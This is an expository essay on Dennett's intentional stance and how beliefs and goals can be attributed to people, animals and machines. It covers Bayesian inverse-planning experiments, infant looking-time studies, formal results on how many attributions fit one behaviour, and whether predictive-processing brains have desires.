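A machine could in principle hold conversations by looking up everything said so far in an enormous table and giving the reply stored there. With a good enough table, it would be as easy to predict from beliefs and desires as a person is, so it seems to meet Dennett's criterion for being a believer, even though it never works anything out.

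Dennett accepted that systems can have the same beliefs while working very differently. Stich describes two imaginary robots from Dennett's earlier writing that both act like a woman called Mary. One has internal processes much like hers. The other uses a different computational method, so its delays and errors may differ from Mary's, but attributing her beliefs to it predicts its actions equally well. The look-up table is an extreme version of the second robot.

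*True Believers* contains the basis for a reply, although it does not discuss look-up tables. Dennett pointed out there that small increases in what a system can do tend to require enormous increases in its internal complexity. If a person could say any of 1,000 things at each turn of a conversation, a table covering ten turns would need 1,000¹⁰ or 10³⁰ entries, over a hundred times the number of atoms in a human body. A brain is small and fast and keeps learning, so it must produce its behaviour more efficiently. In practice, then, anything voluminously predictable from beliefs and desires is not a look-up table. This will not satisfy someone who thinks the table would have no beliefs even if it could exist.

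### Why the strategy works

Even if all these replies succeed, they do not explain why a system can be predicted from beliefs and goals at all. This matters most in new situations. The animal discussed earlier chooses a side by a fixed rule instead of calculating probabilities. In the original experiment, an observer could predict its choices perfectly by assuming that it wanted the reward and weighed the evidence sensibly. If the stimulus then began to appear equally often on both sides, a rational agent would eventually change its choices, but this animal would not. The observer could not predict this from the earlier success, and would have to test the animal in the new conditions or find out how it makes its choices.

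Dennett acknowledged this gap. He said the easy answer to why the strategy works on people is that evolution has designed them to believe and want what they ought to. He wrote "We just do not know" about the hard answer, which would explain how the machinery in their heads achieves this.

The intentional stance can predict behaviour without explaining how the brain produces it. Dennett predicted that if someone asked 1,000 American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than 900 would say 35. He would have expected the same of Martian mathematicians, whatever they had inside their heads, so his being right about the Americans would not show how human brains multiply. He therefore called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology", since it assumes the rationality that psychology is supposed to explain.

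Dennett thought that scientists could use the intentional stance as a starting point. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another assumes that something understands the message. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by showing how parts that understand nothing could do the same job. Saying that a group of neurons "predicts" the activity of another group requires the same kind of explanation. The simple networks that settle on an estimate by exchanging errors are an attempt to provide one.

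A popular theory in 1981 held that the brain contains a language of thought. On this theory, each belief that an observer can usefully attribute to a person corresponds to an internal state, with parts that resemble the words of a sentence. Dennett expected some version of it to turn out right, mainly because nobody had worked out a plausible alternative in any detail. But he insisted that it was a separate claim, since there is a pattern in people's behaviour whether or not a similar pattern in their brains produces it.

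By 1991 Dennett was more sceptical that beliefs are as precise as they seem. He made a set of images, starting with dots scattered most densely around five vertical lines. His program then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots in a column and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars gradually appeared, although no step specified where their edges should be. He suggested that beliefs may similarly seem precise because people put them into words, while the underlying brain states are much less definite. The Bayesian brain hypothesis, which Dennett later took up, offers a less sentence-like mechanism, in which probability distributions guide what a person does.

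## How people infer what others believe and want

Dennett's procedure starts from what a person ought to believe and want, and predicts what they will do. Observers often have to reason in the opposite direction, because they can see a person's actions but not the beliefs and desires behind them. Vision scientists face the same kind of problem when they ask how the brain gets from a signal to its cause, and some cognitive scientists have given it the same kind of answer. They propose that taking the intentional stance is itself a form of Bayesian inference:

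P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is how plausible each combination of beliefs and desires was before the person acted. The observer gets the likelihood by assuming that people plan sensibly. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) traces this assumption to Dennett and explains that it lets an observer choose among the infinitely many possible explanations of an action. Researchers call the method inverse planning because the observer runs a model of planning backwards.

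### A detour past a café

Suppose a woman looking for lunch walks past an open café and looks round the corner, where a crêpe van sometimes parks. The van isn't there, so she comes back and goes into the café. An observer who knows nothing about her might start by assigning equal probability to four combinations of belief and desire. The observer then estimates how likely someone with each combination would be to make the detour.

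| She prefers | She thinks the van is | Prior | Probability of the detour | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crêpes | There | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Crêpes | Away | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| The café | There | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |
| The café | Away | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |

The detour raises the probability that she wanted crêpes from 50% to 92%, and the probability that she expected to find the van from 50% to 79%. The observer has attributed to her a false belief and a desire for something that was never in view.

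The two conclusions depend on each other. If the observer learns that she had read a notice saying the van was away, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability that she wanted crêpes falls to 80%. If the observer learns instead that she prefers the café, the detour gives no information about what she believed.

Both conclusions also depend on the assumption that people avoid unnecessary walking. Suppose that she did not mind walking and that, whatever she believed about the van, she would look round the corner with probability 0.9 if she wanted crêpes and 0.5 if she preferred the café. The probability that she wanted crêpes would then rise only to 64%, and the probability that she expected the van would stay at 50%.

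In the published models, a planning program calculates these likelihoods. It computes the expected utility of each possible action, given the beliefs and desires in question, and subtracts a small penalty for each step. It then makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. If one of two actions has an expected utility one unit higher than the other, the person takes it 92% of the time when β is 2.5 and 62% of the time when β is 0.5.

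### Aliens in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared models of this kind with people's judgments. They showed 16 people animations of a small circle moving through a simple maze and told them the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was.

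In each maze, a wall rose from the bottom edge, with goal A in the top right corner and goal B in the bottom right. When the wall was solid, an alien going over the top could have been heading for either goal, and people rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, an alien heading for B could have gone straight through. When it went over the top instead, people took the unused route into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

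In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw an alien travel to its goal and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues tested three inverse-planning models and a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien has just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments, on animations not used to fit that model.

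| | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, so most of those judgments are weak evidence that people think about plans at all. The third experiment is better evidence because it compared two cases that the simple rule cannot tell apart. If an alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot, people expected it to do so again from a new starting place, but if it had only gone around a wall, they expected it to take a direct route.

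No single model best fitted people's judgments in all three experiments, which recalls the complaint that Bayesian modellers choose their priors after seeing the data. Baker and colleagues could partly answer this complaint, because in each experiment the model that fitted best also made the aliens' movements most probable. An ideal observer who had seen only the animations would therefore have picked the same model.

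### Lunch from a food truck

These models assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, so they could not attribute a false belief to it. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed this assumption. In its animations, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spaces, and he can see the Korean truck in the nearer one. In one animation, he walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other space, and returns to the Korean one.

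People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. Unlike the woman's return to the café, his return matters because he could have bought Lebanese food and chose not to.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three rivals.

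| | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Weighted cues from the student's movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The third row shows the same pattern as the café example, in which free walking gave some evidence about what the woman wanted but none about what she believed. The last row is less favorable to the full model, because a formula that mentioned no plans predicted people's judgments about beliefs just as well. However, the formula needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters, whereas people's judgments were more finely graded. The full model predicted judgments about desires successfully, but also fairly coarsely. It distinguished seven broad types of scene, but within a type its predictions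 had no detectable relationship to the small differences in people's ratings.

A second experiment reversed the problem by asking 176 people to work out where three food carts were from the path of someone looking for lunch. They knew which carts the person preferred and that the two favourites might be closed. If the person looked north, then west, and then went back to the north cart, people concluded that the favourite cart was in the west and closed, and that the second favourite was in the north. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the rival models, even though the movement-based formula now had 48 weights. Baker and colleagues had not developed their model for this task, so its success is more impressive than a close fit in the first experiment would be.

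Even so, they placed their claim at Marr's top level. They argue that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires constrain each other, as in the café example, but they don't claim that the brain considers every combination at once. An observer might settle on the student's desires first and then use them to work out what he had believed. The results also don't show that observers rely on a theory of how rational agents behave. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had pointed out in 2009 that observers might instead run their own planning in reverse, asking which goal would have made them take that path. This is close to Stich's suggestion that people interpret others by imagining themselves in the same position.

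### Infants and the jumping ball

Babies seem to expect agents to act efficiently long before they can talk about beliefs. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) credit the first demonstration to a series of experiments that began with *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). These experiments rely on infants' tendency to look longer at events that violate their expectations.

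In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003), Csibra describes an experiment he helped run. Infants repeatedly watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the ball either jumping as before or going straight across. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, which was now a needlessly long way to reach the other ball. If they had only memorised the movement, they should have found the straight path more surprising and looked longer at that instead.

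Other infants first saw the ball make the same jump with the obstacle behind it, so the ball had nothing to jump over. These infants did not later show the same surprise at the jump. The infants in the main experiment therefore can't simply have preferred looking at jumps.

In an experiment Csibra describes, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most later copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around her shoulders, as if they understood that she would otherwise have used her hands.

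These infants were probably not taking the intentional stance, despite the title of the 1995 paper. Csibra argues that they took a simpler "teleological stance", which relates an action to its goal and the physical obstacles in the way, without attributing any mental states. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), from the same research group, illustrates the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a desire. The paper argues that children build the second kind of explanation out of the first. The maze models of 2009 were also of the simpler kind, with goals and walls but no separate beliefs.

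According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children by age five attribute beliefs and desires to others by assuming that people plan to get the most benefit for the least effort. When they wrote, researchers did not yet know how this ability begins in infancy.

### When the planner is not rational

The close fits in these experiments come from situations that suit the theory. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenes with food trucks but left five out of the analysis because they showed behavior that no rational agent would produce. Their results don't show what observers do when an action makes no sense.

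*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) reports that a full inverse-planning model predicted people's judgments less accurately as the task grew more complex. A version with an added bias based on how predictable each plan was matched people's judgments better, and its accuracy did not fall with complexity. Observers may be unable or unwilling to work out the best plan for every possible goal, and so favour goals whose plans are easy to foresee.

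The standard models also treat mistakes as random. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses such a rule, under which an agent is more likely to choose actions that seem to take less effort but sometimes chooses a worse one by chance. Chance is a poor explanation of Stich's boy at the lemonade stand, who gives the wrong change because he is bad at sums and will probably do it again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) addresses this problem by including agents with limited reasoning in a Bayesian account of how people understand minds. An observer who used such a model could attribute the boy's mistake to his limitations instead of to a strange belief or desire.

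Observers may also expect people to be more rational than they are. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan well when they walk towards food, which animals have done throughout their evolution, but badly in many of the choices that behavioural economists study. Observers might assume good planning in both cases, which could explain why demonstrations of human irrationality are so surprising.

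If people do infer goals in roughly this way, that would help explain why the intentional stance comes naturally to them. They can identify a goal from a few seconds of movement and then use it to predict what will happen in new circumstances. But this theory describes the observer and does not settle whether the observed system is Bayesian. The jumping ball and the aliens had no priors or posteriors. They followed paths that experimenters had drawn, yet people's inferences were as orderly as if the ball and the aliens had been planning.

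Adults in the maze experiments had also been told to expect intelligent aliens. In everyday life, people have to decide for themselves whether something is an agent. Baker and colleagues proposed that people do this by comparing how well an intentional model and a purely physical model explain its movements. On this approach, the fact that a lectern stays still is no evidence that it wants to stay there, because the physical model also predicts that it will.

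### Expecting one's own reactions

Dennett instead used the Bayesian brain to explain how people's expectations about themselves affect the way the world seems to them. His argument in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* (Dennett, 2015), partly adapted from a 2013 piece, begins with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. When a ball breaks a window, people think they see the ball cause the damage. Hume held that experience has taught them to expect a break after such an impact, and that they mistake this inner expectation for something they can see in the world.

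Dennett thought predictive coding could explain how this happens. A brain has to anticipate whatever matters to the animal, such as whether a cup will hold liquid or a door will open. A person's own behaviour also matters to them, so their brain should have accurate expectations about what they will do, think and even expect next.

Dennett's example is the cuteness of babies. Someone who looks into a crib expects to see a baby and to feel an urge to cuddle it. When the urge arrives, there is no prediction error, and the brain takes this as confirmation that the baby has the expected property. For Dennett, experiencing a baby as cute consists of this series of expectations and confirmations. A baby's face could still make people protective if they had no expectations about their own reactions, but they could not notice its cuteness or talk about it.

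Dennett suggests that conversation shapes people's awareness of their own minds, because others want to know what is going on in those minds. People who have to tell others what they are about to do need some way of predicting their own actions.

Dennett's cuteness example is a proposal about how brains might work, and he offers no experiment to test it. The proposal also needs to explain why people who correctly predict their own urge should feel that they have perceived a fact about the baby. If it can explain this, the same idea might apply to goals. Someone who watches a ball jump over a wall seems to see it trying to reach the other side, and does not feel that they are choosing a strategy for predicting it.

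## How many sets of beliefs and goals fit one behaviour

In the maze and food-truck experiments, the experimenters gave people a handful of goals to choose from. Without such a list, an observer could consider any combination of beliefs and goals, and several mathematicians have asked how many combinations would fit the same behaviour. The oldest relevant result comes from statistics and concerns only beliefs.

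### Unbeaten rules and their priors

The complete class theorem goes back to work the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. It is about rules for choosing an action from uncertain evidence. One rule beats another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. When there are only finitely many states, observations and actions, every rule that no other rule beats is optimal for some prior.

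Take the animal that is waiting for a stimulus on its left or right. Faint evidence arrives with probability 0.4 if the stimulus is on the right and 0.6 if it is on the left. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the animal has four possible rules that involve no randomness:

| Rule | Errors if the stimulus is on the right | Errors if it is on the left | Optimal if the prior for the right is |
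|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0% | 100% | 0.6 or more |
| Always go left | 100% | 0% | 0.4 or less |
| Go left if the evidence arrives, otherwise right | 40% | 40% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Go right if the evidence arrives, otherwise left | 60% | 60% | never |

Going against the evidence does worse than following it in both cases, so no prior makes it optimal. Each of the other rules is optimal under a range of priors.

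With infinitely many states, some unbeaten rules are limits of optimal rules but aren't optimal for any prior themselves. For example, a person might estimate an object's height by reporting exactly what they measure. Any prior would pull some of their estimates away from the measurement, but the pull weakens as the prior widens, so this rule is the limit of the optimal rules for wider and wider priors.

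Under the theorem, an observer can treat any unbeaten rule as if it came from a prior or a series of priors. This does not show that the animal represents a prior, since a fixed list of responses can also be unbeaten. The prior need not be accurate. Always going right is optimal if the prior probability of a stimulus on the right is 0.6 or more, even if every stimulus then appears on the left.

The theorem does not cover all behaviour. In the tilt experiment that Rahnev and Denison reanalysed, a person who consistently favours "clockwise" could be using a strategy that no other beats, because it is optimal for someone who expects more clockwise tilts. But if a person's threshold drifts at random from trial to trial, and their sensory noise is Gaussian, some fixed threshold would produce fewer errors on both clockwise and anticlockwise tilts, so no prior makes the drifting threshold optimal.

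Wald's theorem also takes the likelihoods and the loss from each error as given. An observer who doesn't know what the animal wants can fit many more sets of beliefs and goals to its behaviour. Even going against the evidence would be optimal for an animal that wanted to avoid the stimulus and had no strong expectation about where the stimulus would be.

### Beliefs and goals in an imagined environment

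McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system by its behaviour alone, as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions. They assume the observer knows the complete rule, including what the system would do in situations it never meets, but nothing about how the system works inside.

An attribution in their framework is an imagined environment. It responds to each of the system's actions with an input to the system's sensors and a signal of success or no success, which the system cannot see. The way the environment works represents the system's beliefs about the world, and the success signal represents its goals. The observer may attribute the environment to the system, whatever the system's real surroundings, if no other rule for choosing actions would have a better chance than the system's own of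 achieving at least one success in that environment.

Suppose a small robot always moves towards the brighter side. It might want to recharge its battery and believe that sunlight is strongest there. It might instead want to get out of a box and believe that the light is coming through a gap. Either combination of goal and belief makes the same movements optimal.

Every system has at least one attribution, although it may be trivial. If success is impossible in the imagined environment, no rule does better than any other, so every rule is optimal, including a lectern's rule of doing nothing. Some systems meet a stronger condition: they have an attribution that makes their rule the only optimal one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that these are exactly the deterministic systems, which always do the same thing after the same history.

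Randomness disqualifies a system because one that acts randomly can never be the only optimal system. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at each step to decide which way to turn. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of many robots with fixed instructions, one for each possible series of tosses. At least one of those robots does as well as the average, and so at least as well as the coin-tossing robot.

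For a deterministic system, McGregor and colleagues build an environment around the system's own rule. Its inputs are random, so any situation may come up. Each step has a 75% chance of success, but once the system departs from the rule, all later steps fail. A system that never departs from the rule is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs on its first action has only one chance, so it succeeds 75% of the time. One that first departs on its second action has two chances and succeeds 94% of the time.

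The observer attributes to the system the belief that it must act exactly as it does or lose any chance of reaching its goal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that this would rarely be a useful explanation, and it resembles the lectern's supposed wish to stay where it is. But it rules out testing for agency by checking whether a system's behaviour is uniquely optimal for some beliefs and goal. A wind-up clock would pass that test, and a person who decided by tossing a coin would fail it.

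The result also bears on Dennett's 1981 view that rival interpretations of a person hardly matter in practice because human behaviour is so rich. In this case, rival interpretations remain even though the observer already knows everything the system would ever do. In classical theorems of decision theory, which start from a person's preferences, the utilities that fit those preferences differ only in fairly simple ways, such as their scale. McGregor and colleagues point out that the attributions in their framework can differ greatly in character. Dennett could reply that an attribution captures no real pattern if it merely repeats the system's rule, because it is then no shorter than the rule. This reply would exclude the artificial attribution, but it would not settle whether the robot wants to recharge or to escape.

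### Acting as if nothing had worked

An attribution should also make sense over time, so if the robot has certain beliefs now, it should have suitably revised beliefs after its next input. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always attribute such revised beliefs to a system that is optimal among all possible rules, but that the revision may differ from ordinary Bayesian updating.

In their example, a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to environment X. If the step fails, it leads to environment Y. The system cannot distinguish X from Y with its sensors. It has to take action A to succeed in X and action B to succeed in Y.

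The system should take B, as if it were in Y, even though ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9. It is in X only if it has already succeeded, and further successes have no value. If the right action always works, taking A leaves the chance of at least one success at 90%, while taking B raises it to 100%. Similarly, a lost hiker who has texted for help but doesn't know whether the message got through should look for a better signal, even if the message was probably delivered.

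To match this behaviour, the observer has to update the system's beliefs as if it had learned that the first step failed. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. The system has not learned this, and the step fails only one time in ten. After the first step, the observer treats the system as certain that it is in Y, although anyone using the same evidence just to predict what happens next would give Y a probability of 0.1.

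The observer can keep ordinary Bayesian updating by changing the goal instead. McGregor and colleagues proved that an observer can replace any imagined environment with one in which success happens at most once, without changing any rule's chance of success. In the new environment, nothing the system does in X can count as a success. The system now believes it is probably in X, as Bayes' rule requires, but it takes B because it can get what it wants only in Y. The two attributions explain the same action with different beliefs and desires, much as different combinations of prior and cost function can explain the same responses in perception experiments.

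For any deterministic system, however it works, there is some set of beliefs and goals that fits its behaviour, with the beliefs changing as Bayes' rule requires. This weakens the argument that an animal's brain is Bayesian because such a set fits its behaviour. The fit is better evidence about the animal if researchers settled on its goal and its model of the environment before they looked at the behaviour.

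### When memory runs out

The guarantee of consistent updating can fail if a system has limited memory. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A motorway has an endless series of identical exits. The driver wants to take the second one but can never remember whether they have passed any, so they can only leave with the same probability, e, at every exit.

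The driver succeeds by continuing once and then leaving, which has probability (1 − e) × e. This probability peaks at 25%, when e is 0.5, so tossing a coin is the only optimal strategy for a driver with no memory. Random behaviour can therefore be uniquely optimal if the observer compares a system only with others that have the same limits.

Suppose the driver has passed the first exit. After updating, the observer would say the driver believes the next exit is the right one. A driver who believed this should leave, but the absent-minded driver still leaves only half the time. From this point on, even a driver with no memory would do better by leaving 99% of the time. The observer therefore can't attribute the updated belief to the driver, because the driver has nowhere to store it.

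The proof that updating works requires that if a system could follow either of two rules, it could also follow one until a particular series of events has happened and then switch to the other. A system with little memory may be unable to tell that the series has happened. McGregor and colleagues also describe a deterministic system with a fixed number of memory states that has the same problem, so randomness is not the cause.

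Every animal has a limited memory. An observer who ignores this can always find an artificial attribution in which beliefs update consistently. But if the observer explains behaviour as the best an animal can do with its limited memory, the theorem no longer guarantees that the animal's beliefs will update consistently, so finding that they do would be more informative.

### Looking inside the system

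An observer who can see a system's internal states might hope to find fewer sets of beliefs and goals that fit its behaviour. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) asked when an observer can treat such states as beliefs. The observer chooses a model of how hidden causes produce the inputs, and assigns each internal state a probability distribution over those causes. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system from one state to another, updating the old state's distribution on that input by Bayes' rule gives the new state's distribution.

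One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input and stores only the difference between how many of each it has received. A counter at a shop door works like this if it adds 1 when someone enters and subtracts 1 when someone leaves. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the entries and exits. Suppose the first coin gives "enter" two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, and both were equally probable at first. Each entry then doubles the odds that the first coin is the one in use. A reading of 2 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

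But the observer could equally choose coins that give "enter" three-quarters and one-quarter of the time. Each entry would then triple the odds, and the same reading of 2 would mean a probability of 0.9. Both interpretations are consistent, so the observer couldn't decide between them by examining the counter. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside a machine, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, could settle the choice.

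Some machines allow only trivial interpretations. If one input can move a machine from its current state to any of several others, the observer generally has to assign the same belief to all of them, because Bayes' rule gives only one posterior. If every state can follow every other after any input, all the states must represent the same belief, so the machine never learns. This would seriously restrict how an observer could interpret noisy brains, but it applies to exact inference, and Virgo and colleagues left approximate inference for later work.

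Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, considered systems that also act. They proved that if a system can keep itself or its surroundings within some acceptable range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. A belief here is a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached. Suppose a thermostat keeps a heater on only while a room is between 19°C and 21°C, and off only while it is between 21°C and 23°C. While the heater is on, an observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the temperature is between 19°C and 21°C.

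The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which keeps a door open just by being there. But the doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue and affect what the detective does next. Virgo and colleagues think that many systems of interest fall between the two. They suggest that an interpretation is less trivial when a system's internal states are closely intertwined with its surroundings, but they do not yet have a way to measure this.

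According to McGregor and colleagues, authors in the free energy literature tend to look for a single, privileged set of beliefs, which they relate to the system's actual or typical environment. Virgo and colleagues don't need the steady state that the free energy principle assumes, because the beliefs they attribute don't have to be true. On their account, the counter at the shop door can have beliefs about coins that don't exist.

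Tying beliefs to the actual environment would rule out the coins, but it would also make it harder to describe a system that is mistaken, perhaps because someone has moved it to a place that its model doesn't fit. Since many interpretations are consistent with the same behaviour, supporters of the free energy principle need some reason besides consistency to prefer the beliefs they single out, though this does not refute the principle.

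### Agent or device

An observer who wants to predict a system has to attribute one set of beliefs and goals to it, or none. Baker and colleagues suggested that people compare an intentional model of an object's movements with a physical one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to make this kind of comparison.

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. From its path, they calculated how likely the triangle was to be a device or an agent, starting from even odds. A device's next move would depend only on its last move and what was directly in front of it. An agent would head for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Either could depart from its usual behaviour at an unknown rate.

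| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 100 million to 1 for a device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Over 10 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | Over 900 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The inefficient path still favoured an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. The random path was hard to explain with either model, so odds of 12 to 1 for the device model don't mean it was a good explanation.

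The odds also depend on which agents the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. A device explained this path much better than an agent with a single fixed goal, but an agent that could change its goal explained it better still. The path along the walls might have favoured an agent if avoiding walls had been a possible goal. If the observer allows every imagined environment in McGregor and colleagues' framework, then for any deterministic device, some agent will make exactly the same moves. The result then depends on how probable the observer thought each agent and device was beforehand.

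One natural choice is to give simpler descriptions a higher prior, for example by halving the probability for each extra bit of length. Orseau and colleagues apply this idea informally to some of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws give a simpler description. A neural network that plays the board game Go is much simpler to describe as wanting to win, because its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. Favouring simpler descriptions is close to Dennett's own test for a real pattern.

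However, a device can contain a general planning program together with a goal. Its description then needs to be longer than the agent's only by the length of that program, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting computing time, which penalises a device that has to do a lot of planning. But this may make everything look like an agent, so they would also lower the prior for agents.

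McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better. They suspect that bounded rationality, the study of how to decide well with limited resources, will provide one. The absent-minded driver illustrates why this might help. If an observer takes the driver's lack of memory into account, they can find a problem to which tossing a coin is the only best solution, and it is the problem the driver actually has. They will never find such a problem if they ignore the lack of memory.

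### Simplicity and irrationality

People also act against their own interests because of biases and confusion, and allowing for this makes their goals harder to infer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function will fit that behaviour, given a suitable planner.

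Consider again the woman who walked past a café to look for a crêpe van. All of these explanations fit her behaviour:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Crêpes | Sensibly, with some ordinary mistakes |
| Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| To make each movement that she in fact makes | She takes the action she values most at that moment |
| Not to make any of those movements | She takes the action she values least at that moment |
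| To avoid crêpes | As a sensible person with the opposite desires would |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation most people would give, that she wants crêpes, is not the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the person's behaviour with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions can turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations in the middle of the table. Each of these is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

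Reversing an explanation is just as easy, because it takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function. The explanation that she wants crêpes and chooses sensibly is therefore hardly any simpler than the explanation that she wants to avoid them and chooses whatever serves her goals worst. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them, and a machine that adopted the reversed explanation would try to keep this woman away from crêpe vans.

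They also argue that a reasonable explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. A reasonable explanation would have to say how large this effect was for each person and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational. These are good reasons to expect complexity, but Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture. The argument about reversed goals does not depend on it, because even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest of all, its reverse would be almost as simple.

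The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation took a single character and its reverse took millions. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a language in which basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, are short. This seems fair, since anyone who designed such a language to favour the reasonable explanation would already have to know which explanation was reasonable.

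Evidence from inside the brain might help, because the argument is only about behaviour. Researchers might find, for example, that the woman's brain predicts a pleasant taste as she approaches the van. But they would still have to decide which internal signals count as wanting something, and even the simple counter at the shop door has more than one consistent interpretation.

In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which desires are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Dennett's rules about what people ought to believe and want are assumptions of this kind, and infants' expectation that agents will take efficient routes may be another. With these assumptions, an observer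 can reasonably conclude that the woman wanted crêpes, but her behaviour could not have shown that the assumptions were right.

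## Whether a predicting brain has desires

An observer explains why the woman walked past the café by attributing to her a belief that the van might be there and a desire for crêpes. In a Bayesian model with a cost function, the posterior corresponds to the belief and the cost function to the desire. Active inference replaces the cost function with a prediction, so it seems to have a counterpart only for the belief. Philosophers disagree about whether the theory leaves out desire or includes it under another name.

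### Two directions of fit

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) defines the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, as the view that explaining purposeful action takes both beliefs and desires, that desires cannot be reduced to beliefs, and that only desires motivate. Someone who believes there is a crêpe van round the corner will go there if they want crêpes, stay away if they hate the smell, and ignore it if they don't care. Desire in this sense includes moral approval and considered preferences as well as hunger and thirst.

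Some philosophers reject the theory. In *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, Bromwich (2009) discusses how the theory conflicts with the view that believing an act is right is enough to motivate a person to do it.

Beliefs and desires also differ in what should happen when they don't match the world. Someone who believes it is raining when it isn't should change the belief, but someone who wants rain when there isn't any is not mistaken, and has a reason to change the world if they can. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. In *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, Dewhurst (2017) points out that someone who believes it is raining will pick up an umbrella, while someone who wants it to rain might complain about the heat or invest in cloud seeding.

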